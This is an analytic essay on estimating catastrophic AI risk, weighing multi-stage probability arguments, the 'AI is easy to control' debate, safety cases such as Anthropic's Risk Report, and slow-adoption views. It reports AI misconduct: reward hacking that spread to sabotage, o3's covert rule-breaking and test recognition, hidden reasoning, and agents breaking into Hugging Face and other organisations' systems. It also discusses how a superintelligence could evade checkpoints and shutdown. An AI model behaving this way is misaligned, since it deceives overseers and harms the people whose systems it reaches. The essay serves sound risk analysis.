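Bentham's Bulldog denied committing the multiple-stage fallacy because he had made each estimate conditional on the earlier safeguards failing. He noted that people also make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply the probabilities. He thought Silver's case was different because a candidate who had passed three stages would very likely pass the rest, while a misaligned AI might still get caught.

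Harms answered that calling an estimate "conditional" isn't the same as imagining the condition. Bentham's Bulldog expects better alignment methods to work partly because developers can shape an AI's drives through reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for the behaviour its trainers want. But that step in the list assumes reinforcement learning has already failed. If removing such reasons cut the 70% for better methods to 40%, the total would double to 5.2%. Harms would also merge the two alignment rows into one with a 91% chance of success. This leaves the total at 2.6%, but it prompts readers to ask whether they would have said 91% if nobody had split the question.

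This is a good objection to the numbers, but it doesn't show that the true figure is high. Harms's own proposal still has two stages, since humanity might not build superintelligence, and things might turn out fine if it does. Putting every safeguard into "might turn out fine" removes the temptation to count the same reason twice, but it also makes it harder to see which safeguard a person is relying on. The table shows, for example, that in nearly two-thirds of all Bentham's Bulldog's futures, things turn out fine because roughly today's training methods succeed.

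Harms also wrote that Yudkowsky and Soares are "arguably" less confident than their critic, Bentham's Bulldog. The figures give this claim little support. Bentham's Bulldog is 97.4% sure that misaligned AI won't kill or disempower everyone. Harms guesses that Yudkowsky is about 99% sure of catastrophe *if* somebody builds a strong superintelligence without a breakthrough in alignment, though he says Yudkowsky doesn't stand behind any such number. On the same condition, Bentham's Bulldog's figures give roughly a 10% chance of catastrophe (0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8), so he is about 90% sure there would be no catastrophe. Harms has a better case if the condition is dropped, because Yudkowsky and Soares think humanity might still choose not to build superintelligence. Soares's figure of "above 90%" could then mean he is either more or less confident than Bentham's Bulldog.

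### Checking that the two totals sum to one

Catastrophe and its absence can't both be unlikely, so people can check their own estimates for consistency. They can list what would have to happen for catastrophe and, separately, what would have to happen for humanity to avoid it, then estimate the probability of each outcome from its own list alone. The two probabilities should add up to one. Someone who expects alignment to be easy or AI to spread slowly can do the same with that claim and its denial.

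Suppose she lists five steps to catastrophe and five requirements for survival, and gives each item a modest 60%. Each list multiplies out to about 8%, so together they miss 84% of futures. In some of those futures, governments never cooperate but alignment proves easy and people survive anyway, so cooperation wasn't a requirement. In others, the AI systems obey their owners and one owner uses them to kill everybody, which is a route to catastrophe she left out. She has to count each of these futures as either catastrophe or survival. If she instead lists alternative routes to each outcome, the two totals can add up to more than 100%, such as 140%.

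She shouldn't fix the totals by scaling them up until they sum to one. With five steps in each list, this would give catastrophe a 50% chance. If she had split one of the survival requirements in two and given both halves 60%, it would give catastrophe 62.5%, even though she had learned nothing new about AI.

The lists also have to be about the same event and the same date. "No catastrophe by 2070" includes a world in which people are still in control in 2071 but still in danger. Lifland's question is about reaching lasting safety, so that world would count as a failure on his list and a success on Carlsmith's.

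Matching totals prove nothing if each item in one list is just the negation of an item in the other. Carlsmith restated his argument first as three premises of 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to about 5%, and then as three ways to avoid catastrophe, with probabilities of 35%, 65% and 80%, which together give about 95%. Each figure in the second list is 100% minus the corresponding figure in the first, so the two totals had to add up to 100%. He says he tried to make his numbers consistent and found the exercise somewhat helpful, but doubts that it removed much bias. A stricter check would use a second list that divides the claim differently, preferably written by someone who hadn't seen the first.

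Harms divides one row of Bentham's Bulldog's table, the 60% chance that people shut AI down after a near miss, into five requirements. The AI has to be frightening, and people have to notice, unite against it, win, and keep the technology banned more or less permanently. At 80% each, the chance of a shutdown is 33%. Harms's objection to other people's lists also applies to his own, since a ban might need to last only until researchers solve alignment. Without the last requirement, the figure is 41%. But Bentham's Bulldog can also test his 60% by listing the ways a shutdown could fail. Harms thinks governments are more likely to respond to a disaster by taking over the research and racing one another. If Bentham's Bulldog gives that response a 50% chance, at most 50% is left for a shutdown, so he can't keep his 60%.

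## Assumptions behind the claim that advanced AI will be easy to align or control

Bentham's Bulldog gives a probability of nearly two-thirds that things turn out fine because roughly today's training methods make superintelligent AI safe enough. The AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope made the fullest case for this view in their essay *AI is easy to control* (2023). They put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. Belrose later explained that this figure excludes catastrophes in which people misuse AI.

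Pope had recently written an essay attacking the idea of a "sharp left turn", in which AI suddenly becomes far more capable and its values diverge from ours. The essay won him a $50,000 first prize from Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Carlsmith worked, according to Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI*. So at least some people who worry about AI had taken his arguments seriously.

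Belrose and Pope compare training an AI with raising a child. Parents can only work from outside, through example, reward and punishment, and yet most children grow up reasonably decent. Developers can reach inside an AI system and change it directly, so they should get better results. Written out as premises, the argument needs at least these six:

| | Premise | Support from Belrose and Pope |
|---|---|---|
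| 1 | Developers can see and change everything inside an AI system and decide what information it receives | Argued at length |
| 2 | Training therefore shapes what the system values as well as how it behaves | Argued at length |
| 3 | The system learns human values before it can deceive or overpower people | Argued, partly from how simple those values are |
| 4 | The same methods work on systems far more capable than people | Mostly assumed |
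| 5 | Everyone who builds powerful systems uses the methods | Assumed |
| 6 | If somebody doesn't, well-behaved systems restrain the dangerous ones | Argued briefly by Belrose, in reply to critics |

People who claim that advanced AI will be easy to align or control argue hardest for their premises about how training works today, but mostly assume their premises about systems nobody has built yet and about how other people will behave.

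### Access to the weights

A model's weights are the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. Nobody in this dispute denies that developers can read and alter them. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, adds that nobody could do the same even to a mouse's brain. But he doubts that this access brings understanding. If a language model reliably answers "apple", he thinks a satisfying explanation of why it didn't answer "banana" might take decades of work, whereas an aircraft's designers could quickly explain why their plane pitches left in thin air.

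Soares (2023), in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, makes a similar complaint and adds that he expects research into how models work to show people how to make them more capable before it shows them how to align them.

Pope replied that Soares had misread the essay. Its point about access was that training can adjust the weights directly, even if the person running it has no idea how the system works inside, much as someone can tune a guitar by ear without knowing acoustics. This is a good answer to the complaint about understanding. But a developer who can't explain why a system behaves well has to rely on behavioral tests, so it matters whether the system can tell it is being tested.

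Belrose and Pope thought developers had the advantage because they control everything a system sees. They can place it in a simulated situation, watch what it does, reset its memory and try again. Soares didn't expect this to work for long, because a capable system would have many ways to distinguish a simulation from the real world. In October 2025, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark wrote in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* that signs of situational awareness had "jumped" in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the company had released the month before, and that the model sometimes seemed to act as though it knew it was a tool.

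Byrnes also argued that a future AI might work out something important without any new information, as a person lying in bed can with string theory. Belrose answered that developers can cut a system's reasoning short, return it to an earlier state or force it to explain itself in human language. Forcing it to explain itself looks less dependable now, because Mills's sources said that some unreleased systems hide their reasoning.

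### What training rewards

Developers train models by gradient descent, which calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the system's score, then adjusts the weights to improve it. Belrose and Pope argue that this would dismantle a secret plan to kill people, because the plan would take up circuitry that the system could use to perform better, and training would repurpose it.

Byrnes points out that a person can keep a secret desire for years, through millions of unrelated thoughts, without the brain erasing it. Belrose asks why anyone should expect the human reward system to erase every secret desire, and how Byrnes knows that it doesn't. The human case doesn't settle much about AI because, as Byrnes stresses, brains probably don't learn by gradient descent.

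In a comment on Byrnes's critique of the essay, AI researcher Sam Marks raised a problem that would remain even if gradient descent worked exactly as the essay describes. He agrees that evolution is a misleading guide to how AI training will go, and he expects AI systems to imitate human moral judgments without much difficulty. The problem is that training rewards whatever looks good to the people scoring the system. A system that makes mistakes too subtle for them to notice, or tampers with the sensors they rely on, can score higher than an honest one.

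Marks imagines overseers who press a thumbs-up button whenever they are happy with an answer. If the button press and the happiness always occur together in training, the scores don't favor valuing one over the other. Marks thinks the two goals are about equally simple for a system that understands its situation. The claim that training shapes values therefore also assumes that the score measures what people want.

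*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that Anthropic researchers trained on programming tasks it could pass by cheating, known as reward hacking. After learning to cheat, the model also began to sabotage other work and cooperate with malicious users, though nobody had trained it to do either. Ordinary safety training corrected its behaviour in conversations, but some of the misbehaviour persisted when it worked on tasks by itself.

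The same researchers also found a simple remedy. When they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated almost every time, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90%. So the experiment supports Marks's point about what a bad score can teach a model, as well as Belrose and Pope's point that developers can easily experiment with a model until they find something that helps.

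### Whether good values arrive first

Belrose and Pope argue that human values can't be very complicated, since nearly everyone in a society shares them and children pick them up within a few years. Pope concludes that any natural path to more capable AI will produce an aligned AI before it produces one that could destroy civilization by itself.

One argument that AI will be easy to align is that it learns human values easily. Soares thought this confused knowing what people want, which he considers easy, with caring about it, which he considers "the hard bit". Pope denied the confusion and said the claim was that human values are easy for a system to internalise and connect to its decisions, as well as easy to recognise.

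One of Marks's observations gives Pope some support. Training can't reward a system for fooling its overseers until the system is capable of doing it well, and a system can't come to value the thumbs-up button until it knows the button exists. Good values could take hold before then. But developers usually keep training past that point, when the scores may favour deception. They could stop early, but Marks wants a stronger case that the system's values would be robust enough by then.

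An AI system can deceive people without being able to destroy civilization. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, tested OpenAI models for covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information. One model, o3, took such actions in 13% of tests. After the researchers trained it to reason through a set of rules against scheming before acting, the rate fell to 0.4%. The training hadn't used these kinds of test. But the models sometimes recognised that they were being tested, and they behaved better when they did. The researchers couldn't rule out that this explained part of the improvement.

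These results count against the version of the premise in which values come before any ability to deceive. Pope's version, in which values come before the ability to destroy civilization, is still open because the 13% and 0.4% both come from models without that ability.

### Systems far more capable than people

The essay argues that superhuman AI can be controlled because each generation of controllable systems can help people control the next, so "it looks like this process can continue indefinitely". Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who joined the discussion under Byrnes's post, accepts this if each generation is aligned well enough to make sure the next one is too. He doubts that it follows if people can only guard each generation closely enough to get useful work out of it. If every system smarter than humans were only pretending to cooperate, and would turn on people once its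 work became too hard for them to check, every generation before that point would still have looked like a success.

Greenblatt put the risk of catastrophe at perhaps 15% even for systems with human-level abilities and a machine's speed, if developers carried on as normal. Marks said his main disagreement with Belrose and Pope was probably over whether each generation of AI could align the next, and that an estimate below 1% would require a concrete proposal for how to do it. Soares compared the problem to Newton's mechanics, which passed every test for two centuries but gave wrong answers at very high energies. Physicists could learn from that failure and try again, but he doesn't expect people to get a second attempt with a superintelligence.

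Pope's best evidence was the record up to 2023, in which each of OpenAI's assistant models through GPT-4 had been more reliably aligned than the one before. He saw no strong reason for the trend to reverse. The 2025 results include some successful repairs, but also failures that earlier models were too limited to produce, since a model has to be fairly capable before it can sabotage a project or notice that it is being tested.

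Byrnes worries that the most powerful systems may not resemble today's language models at all. He expects them to learn more as a brain does, changing their own weights as they think. Present models keep their weights fixed while they answer, so developers can test the same system that people will use. A system that keeps learning could change after passing a test. Byrnes asked Belrose and Pope to say that their essay wouldn't apply to AI of this kind, adding that this wouldn't mean conceding that such AI is hard to control. If powerful AI does resemble today's models, he finds many of their claims plausible, along with many pessimistic ones.

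Belrose flatly denied that the argument depends on language models. She thinks it works for any system that developers can train by adjusting its internals, and that they can test a learning system by letting it learn during the test. Another commenter, Kaj Sotala, pointed out that if someone had studied him closely for a year, their predictions wouldn't become useless when he read the morning paper. Byrnes replied that he had years of change in mind. He expects people to use AI for work like running a new company, where a founder has to keep learning unfamiliar things for as long as the job lasts. No test before release could cover all of that. Belrose is probably right that the argument can be extended to such systems, but the record of language models would then be much weaker evidence for it.

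### Other builders and rogue systems

Byrnes remains pessimistic even assuming that alignment has an easy technical solution, because somebody may not use it. People want to win wars, make money and become famous, and some will decide that the best way is to build an AI that ruthlessly pursues the same goal. Others may think it wrong to build only obedient machines, believe that catastrophe is impossible, or want to see what happens. A few would welcome AI as the next step in evolution. If any of these systems is capable enough, it could escape its maker's control.

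Belrose replied that this was out of scope, since the 1% excludes "misuse-flavored failure modes". An estimate can reasonably cover only part of a problem, as long as readers don't treat it as the whole. Bentham's Bulldog, for example, thinks the other routes to catastrophe are about three times as likely as a takeover by misaligned AI. Byrnes's example is also on the boundary between misuse and misalignment. A general who builds a ruthless AI to win a war has misused it, but if it then escapes and takes over, people have also lost control of a misaligned system.

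The word "control" causes a similar problem. Some users can jailbreak a chatbot, getting it to do things its developer tried to prevent. Belrose and Pope argue that this doesn't show AI is hard to control, because a jailbreak is itself a way of controlling it. Marks answered that although the attacker succeeded, the developer wanted a model that would never say something racist, and failed. An AI that is easy for any user to control is therefore not necessarily safe.

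If some people build dangerous AI systems, safety depends on other systems being able to stop those systems. Belrose argued that good people have kept bad people more or less under control for thousands of years, so good AIs should be able to do the same. She found the evidence mixed on whether AI will favour attackers or defenders, and weakly expected it to favour defenders. Another commenter cited the transatlantic slave trade and the destruction of Native American peoples. In both cases nobody restrained the stronger side in time, although humanity as a whole survived.

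People throughout history have also had roughly similar abilities, so Belrose's comparison fits best if no AI system ever gets far ahead of the rest. Her argument for easy control therefore relies partly on the separate claim that AI will progress gradually, and she dismissed a sudden leap in capability as absurdly unlikely.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's investigation, published that August, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. The other 500 or so didn't, so the agents weren't all alike, but agents that stay out of an attack don't necessarily stop it. The incident also counts against the idea that developers already control their systems, because it happened even though OpenAI had every weight and could run as many experiments as it liked. However, people found and contained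 the agents, which were nowhere near able to overpower humanity.

### The checkpoints argument

Some skeptics don't rely on alignment working. They argue that a dangerous superintelligence could arise only if people let it pass a series of checkpoints, and that people could stop it at any of them. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct this argument from several popular versions. The psychologist Steven Pinker gives the shortest, replying "don't build one" to anyone who imagines a malevolent, all-powerful computer that nobody can switch off.

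Four researchers writing in the magazine *Noema* in 2023 argued that a superintelligence would try to preserve humanity because it would need people to supply its energy and chips, just as people need plants to supply oxygen. They argued that it could do without people only in a fully automated economy, and that people would have many chances to reconsider before they built one. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, suggested in 2016 that people would notice a machine exterminating them and turn it off. By 2023 he was warning of existential risk, though his concern was malicious use.

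Swoboda and colleagues set out the argument in three premises:

1. An AI that threatens humanity would have to pass several checkpoints.
2. These include people building it, giving up control of the resources it needs, automating the whole economy, giving it access to weapons of mass destruction, and failing to shut it down.
3. At any checkpoint, people have an opportunity to intervene.

It follows that people can prevent the catastrophe. That is weaker than saying they will, which would require them to recognise the danger in time and agree to act.

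Swoboda and colleagues doubt that people will recognise dangerous AI in time and that developers will hold back when they do. New models have shown abilities that their developers didn't predict, and tools for interpreting models can give convincing but false explanations. When the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause on the most powerful systems in 2023, no leading laboratory joined. More encouragingly, in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI have held back systems that they could have sold, and OpenAI paused some of its training after the Hugging Face attack. But OpenAI was slower to recognise its own part in the attack. It ended on 13 July, Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, which was soon enough in this case.

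Swoboda and colleagues have little hope that checkpoints would work once a superintelligence exists. Such a system could earn money on financial markets, manipulate public opinion, hack into weapons facilities and keep copies of itself in many places. It could also become so entangled with power grids and banks that shutting it down would do great harm. This reply relies heavily on defining a superintelligence as better than people at persuasion and planning, and so good at evading them. The reply is much weaker if AI remains brilliant at some things and poor at others for a long time. Checkpoints might then work, because an AI that can find a flaw in a bank's software might still be unable to persuade anyone to keep it running.

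The argument needs only one intervention to succeed. If each of five checkpoints had an independent 50% chance of stopping a dangerous system, the chance that at least one would work would be about 97%. If the checkpoints all succeeded or failed together, it would be 50%. A system that can talk its way past one checkpoint can probably talk its way past the others, and a government too afraid of its rivals to forbid building the system may also be too afraid to switch it off.

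### Six premises at 90%

Someone who finds Belrose and Pope convincing might give each of their six premises a 90% chance of being true. Multiplying the six gives only a 53% chance that the argument is sound, even though each step seemed strong.

To be consistent, a skeptic who multiplies the probabilities of the steps towards catastrophe must also multiply the probabilities of these premises. But an optimist can borrow Yudkowsky's objections to the multiple-stage fallacy and reply that the premises aren't independent. Suppose there is an 80% chance that AI is the kind of technology whose problems engineers can solve. If it is, each premise has a 99% chance of being true, and if it isn't, each has a 54% chance. Each premise still has a 90% chance overall, but the chance that all six are true rises to 76%.

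The list also demands too much. Well-behaved systems don't have to restrain dangerous ones if everyone uses the methods, and it matters less that somebody ignored the methods if such restraint works. Treating these two premises as independent alternatives raises the 53% to 65%. A pessimist could also reach 53% with six premises for catastrophe, and the two figures can't both be right because they add up to more than 100%.

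The 53% leaves a 47% chance that the argument fails, not a 47% chance of catastrophe. If the argument fails, a fallback probability of catastrophe applies. Even if a sound argument removed all the risk, the fallback would have to be about 2% for the total to be 1%. With a fallback of 5% the total would be 2.3%, and with 50% it would be 23%. Belrose rejected an even split between doom and survival as a starting point because the answer depends on how one divides up the possibilities. She preferred to stay close to what human history suggests, which she took to be a probability far below 50%. Her 1% therefore depends on human history being the right reference class for AI, as well as on anything she and Pope showed about training.

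## Written safety cases and the confidence they can support

Belrose and Pope left critics to find several of the premises behind their argument. In industries where a failure can kill people, engineers write such premises down themselves in a safety case, a documented, evidence-based argument that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the practice to Britain's nuclear industry, which formally introduced it in 1965. The car industry, healthcare and high-rise building have since adopted it. AI researchers began borrowing the idea in earnest in 2024, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have written it into their safety policies.

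### From a reassurance to a chain of claims

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) works through a safety case template by Goemans and colleagues. The template's top claim is that releasing a new AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Two sub-claims support this, that the system wouldn't make attackers any better at familiar attacks, even without safeguards, and that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack.

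Nobody can test a model for a kind of attack that doesn't exist yet. Goemans and colleagues therefore argue that the company would notice such an attack and take the system offline within seven days. This requires monitoring to detect the attack within one day, staff to revise the safety case within the next five, and the company to switch the system off within one more.

Each of these claims rests on a piece of evidence, such as a drill in which staff switched the system off in time. The case also needs an assumption that connects the evidence to the claim, here that staff would act in an emergency as they did in the drill. Barrett and colleagues call this a side-claim. A reader who doubts the case can then point to the part she thinks fails. If she learns that the company ignored its own emergency procedure last year, the drill is weak evidence, so the seven-day promise loses its support,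 and the top claim does too.

Some AI safety cases don't explain why their evidence supports their claims. Feakins and colleagues criticise one that puts evidence directly under the claim that a system poses no risk of new cyberattacks, with no argument linking the two.

### Putting numbers on doubts

Engineers call a specific doubt about a safety case a defeater and record it against the claim it threatens. Barrett and colleagues use a method called Assurance 2.0, in which a claim with an unresolved defeater counts as unsupported, as does every claim above it in the argument. Restoring the claims requires refuting the doubt, changing the system or the argument, or openly accepting the doubt as a remaining risk.

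Barrett and colleagues estimated how likely eight defeaters in the cyber template were to hold up. They adapted the Delphi method, in which a panel of experts gives estimates over several rounds, and had language models play the experts. Seven defeaters got between 62% and 73%, including the doubts that serious attacks may stay secret and that developers have reasons not to shut a system down. The doubt that a model might pass the tests by scheming got 19%. They ran the procedure ten times and got similar figures, which they count in its favour. But the same models would probably give similar figures even if they shared a mistake.

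Barrett and colleagues also tried two ways of combining the probabilities of separate claims. The product method multiplies them, and the sum-of-doubts method adds up the chances that each claim is false and subtracts the total from 100%. The seven-day promise depends on seven parts, three pieces of evidence and four side-claims. With illustrative figures for each, multiplying gave a confidence of about 20%, and adding the doubts gave a negative number, which they rounded up to zero. To reach 95% for this small piece of the case, each part would need a confidence of about 99.3%, which they think would be extremely hard to justify.

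As with Silver's six stages, multiplying the probabilities misleads if the parts depend on one another. They might here, because the same team, with the same budget, might run the monitoring, revise the case and switch the system off. Suppose each of the seven parts has a 90% chance of being true. Multiplying gives 48%, but the answer is 90% if the parts are all true or all false together, and 30% if no two are ever false at once. Adding the seven 10% doubts and subtracting the total from 100% also gives 30%. This is a lower limit however the parts depend on one another, although Barrett and colleagues list independence among the method's assumptions. The seven figures alone can't narrow the answer further than 30% to 90%. If each part had a 99.3% chance, the range would be only 95% to 99.3%.

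Dependence has the opposite effect when safeguards back each other up. If they tend to fail together, multiplying their failure rates overstates the protection they give, as it did for the checkpoints that might stop a dangerous superintelligence.

The product method also penalises careful authors, because each extra claim with any doubt lowers the result. Bloomfield and Rushby, who developed Assurance 2.0, let assessors correct for this by raising the result by hand, which makes it depend on judgment again. They advise using such probabilities mainly for less critical systems.

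Even 95% confidence in a safety case gives only limited reassurance. If a sound case removed all the risk, and the probability of catastrophe with an unsound case were 5%, the remaining risk would be 0.25%. If that probability were 50%, the remaining risk would be 2.5%. Aircraft designers aim for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, thinks no such target makes sense for AI alignment, which has no comparable accident record, but he does think the evidence should get stronger as the possible failure gets worse and harder to reverse.

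### Why Anthropic rates Claude Opus 5.5's risk as low

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026 with a system card, a developer's published account of how it tested a model. In its summary, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low and refers readers to the company's August report for the reasons. The rating covers Anthropic's current models, so it is a much narrower claim than saying that advanced AI will be safe.

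Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is structured like a safety case, with eight claims supporting the overall rating. The table restates these claims and adds three assumptions that the rating also depends on.

| Assumption behind the "low" rating | Where Anthropic argues for it |
|---|---|
| Models are unlikely to be good at doing harm without anyone noticing | Claim 1 |
| The misbehaviour Anthropic already knows about will do little harm | Claim 2 |
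| Severe misalignment in most situations, which nobody has noticed, is very unlikely | Claim 3 |
| Severe misalignment in only some situations, which nobody has noticed, will do little harm | Claim 4 |
| Anthropic would probably prevent a catastrophe if a model were misaligned | Claims 5 and 6, with less confidence in 6 |
| Anthropic has thought of the dangers that matter | Claim 7 |
| The risk that somebody deliberately makes a model misaligned is low | Claim 8 |
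| The lines of evidence for claim 3 don't share a weakness | Not one of the eight claims |
| What was true of the models in July is true of Opus 5.5 | No argument in the card's summary |
| A "low" risk is low enough to release the model | Not one of the eight claims |

Anthropic also lists four ways the argument could fail. Models may hide things better, and recognise tests more often, than Anthropic believes. Their abilities and inclinations may change suddenly as the models grow. Misalignment that appears only in some situations may be harder to find, and more harmful, than Anthropic expects.

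The first two of these would damage several claims at once. Anthropic supports claim 3 with its experience of earlier models, its experiments in deliberately producing misaligned ones, a review of its training methods and its tests of behaviour. It concludes that severe, widespread misalignment is "very unlikely", although it says each line of evidence shows only that this is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Several weak pieces of evidence can together be strong if they are independent. Suppose someone starts with a 20% credence in such misalignment, and each of the four divides the odds by three. Her credence falls to 0.3%. If all four depend on models being unable to hide their behaviour, and so count as one piece of evidence, it falls only to about 8%. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic accepts models may also understand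 its monitoring better than researchers believe, which would weaken both the tests and the safeguards.

Safeguards can also fail for ordinary reasons. A security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), points out that a filter against chemical and biological misuse had an eleven-month gap, which Anthropic did not notice at the time.

Extending the safety case from July's models to Opus 5.5 needs its own argument. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published on 24 July, openly based its case on an earlier model, arguing that Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had rated as very low risk, and showed no worrying new tendencies. Three weeks later, Anthropic had raised that rating from "very low" to "low". Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 explained that incidents during cybersecurity tests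 had made the company less certain. An earlier model's rating is harder to apply to Opus 5.5, which matches or beats Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on many tests. In its favour, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reported that it got the best score so far on an audit of thousands of simulated situations, although a model that recognises simulations could also do well on that audit.

### What outsiders have checked

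Three METR researchers reviewed the misalignment argument in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the work as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so the reviewers could judge whether the conclusions followed from the evidence Anthropic described but couldn't check that evidence against the underlying data. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review and did neither. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summarized the review as questioning the method while agreeing that the risk is low.

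METR has had better access at other times. In March it received an unredacted report on Claude Opus 4.6 along with other materials, and it found the evidence generally clear in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). METR checked the August report most thoroughly on a different danger, that AI will speed up AI research itself. Anthropic shared extensive private data for that check, published as *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from July's models was low but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. The outside testing that Anthropic mentions in the Opus 5.5 card's summary also concerns AI research, so it doesn't support the misalignment rating.

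Outside review can help before the reviewers have read anything. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic, while collecting test records for METR in August, found a set that its own search had missed. Those records led it to a fourth case in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems.

Anthropic's report has still had more outside scrutiny than most alignment research. Navaie examined ten alignment papers, and none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an outside attempt to break its main result, though nine discussed their limitations. Because his sample was so small, he allows that up to 28% of such papers might have had independent checks. He was also the only person judging the papers.

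### When to write the case

Feakins and colleagues object that AI researchers mostly write safety cases for the moment of release. Engineers' confidence in a plane comes from years of design decisions that made a crash less likely, as well as from tests in which it didn't crash. Their safety case follows the plane from the first design until it retires. An AI developer that starts its safety case at release can only argue that it looked for problems and didn't find any.

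A safety case for a training run would have to cover harm the model could do before its release. In August 2026, after an unreleased model reached outside systems during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run and tightened its controls, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The following month, its head of global affairs called for mandatory national safety requirements in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). Tighter controls could be evidence in a safety case for training, but someone would still have to write down the claim they support, such as that a model in training can't reach the internet, and invite others to look for defeaters.

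### Advocacy and the people who answer it

A company that writes a safety case for its own product has a reason to conclude that the product is safe. Barrett and colleagues accept this and give an example. A team that wants to show that a model can't hack might, without meaning to deceive anyone, choose a test so hard that the model fails it.

Their remedy is to have other people attack the case, first within the team, then elsewhere in the company, and finally outside it. They compare the developer to a defence lawyer, whose bias does little harm because a prosecutor argues the other way. In one example they cite, outside reviewers of a missile defence system discovered that it might launch by accident. A participant said the reviewers found the problem because they had no wish to confirm that the system was safe.

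AI reviews also lack some of a court's safeguards. A prosecutor can demand evidence, and neither lawyer decides the verdict. Anthropic decides whether to release its models, and Jurkovic and colleagues worked from a document it gave them, though they expect different terms in future. For the November review, Anthropic could still redact private information, but METR had the right to say whether it had done so.

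Greenblatt has a more basic objection: he thinks that writing safety cases harms developers' reasoning and that they should concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that safety engineers have long complained about "paper safety", in which companies write documents merely to approve what they already wanted to do. They say a safety case done properly is a way of gathering evidence about risks throughout development. This defends the method but gives no reason to think AI companies will do it properly. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for its major launches, resigned in October 2026. In a statement that thezvi quotes in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he said the companies weren't being nearly careful enough and that the problem went deeper than rules.

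Some AI researchers want reviewers to read each safety case alongside a risk case, a written argument that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues reply that Britain's Ministry of Defence, among others, considered risk cases and rejected them. A risk case would at least hold pessimists to the same rules, because they would have to record the defeaters (reasons for doubt) against each of their claims, as safety case writers do. Carlsmith's six-premise argument resembles a risk case, though it concerns the whole world instead of a single system.

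## Assumptions behind confident predictions of slow progress and gradual adoption

Safety cases depend on having enough time to respond. The cyber template that Barrett and colleagues examined gives a company a week to notice a new kind of attack and switch its system off, which is a good safeguard only if a week is soon enough. Belrose's argument that AI is easy to control also assumed that no AI system would suddenly get far ahead of the others. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Narayanan and Kapoor, makes the best-known case that society will have enough time.

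Narayanan and Kapoor present the scenario in "AI as Normal Technology" as their median outcome and attach no probabilities to it. A median leaves as much room for faster outcomes as for slower ones, so anyone who cites the essay to show that catastrophe is very unlikely goes beyond what they claim. They sound surer in their follow-up, where they write that controlling AI without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

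### Six premises

The Knight First Amendment Institute essay sets out a worldview and doesn't number its steps. Its argument needs at least these:

1. Inventing AI methods, building products with them and adopting those products are separate stages, and most benefits and harms come with adoption.
2. Each stage has its own speed limit, which better AI doesn't remove.
3. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are most costly.
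4. AI research has speed limits too, and even if it escaped them, the later stages would stay slow.
5. AI won't get far ahead of people who are using AI themselves, so people can control it from outside.
6. Companies and governments adapt in time.

Narayanan and Kapoor say that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be wrong wholesale than slightly wrong. Multiplying separate probabilities for their six premises would therefore understate how likely the whole view is, as it did for Belrose and Pope's premises. But one failure could also undermine several premises at once. Narayanan and Kapoor think a reader can accept their economic argument, which rests mainly on the first four premises, without accepting their argument about safety.

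### How long each stage takes

In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan illustrates the stages with computer programming. Language models were the invention, and AI code editors were the product. Early adopters now use these editors to make simple apps, and the last stage would be software tailored to each person.

The essay's main historical example is electricity, which barely showed up in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station. Factory owners gained little until they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and organised workers.

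Hospitals, courts and insurers have moved slowly with AI partly because it is hard to foresee how a complex model will fail. Narayanan and Kapoor compiled a list of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime, and found that most still rely on decades-old statistical techniques. The health-records company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis whose inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. The tool looked accurate in Epic's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

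Faster research might change little if firms are slow to adopt the results. Suppose a new method takes two years to invent, four more to turn into reliable products and another 14 for firms to reorganise around. If AI made the inventing ten times faster, the total would fall from 20 years to 18.2. If it made product development ten times faster too, the total would still be 14.6 years. Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* makes the same point about court cases, legal compliance and old computer systems, which competition between firms doesn't remove.

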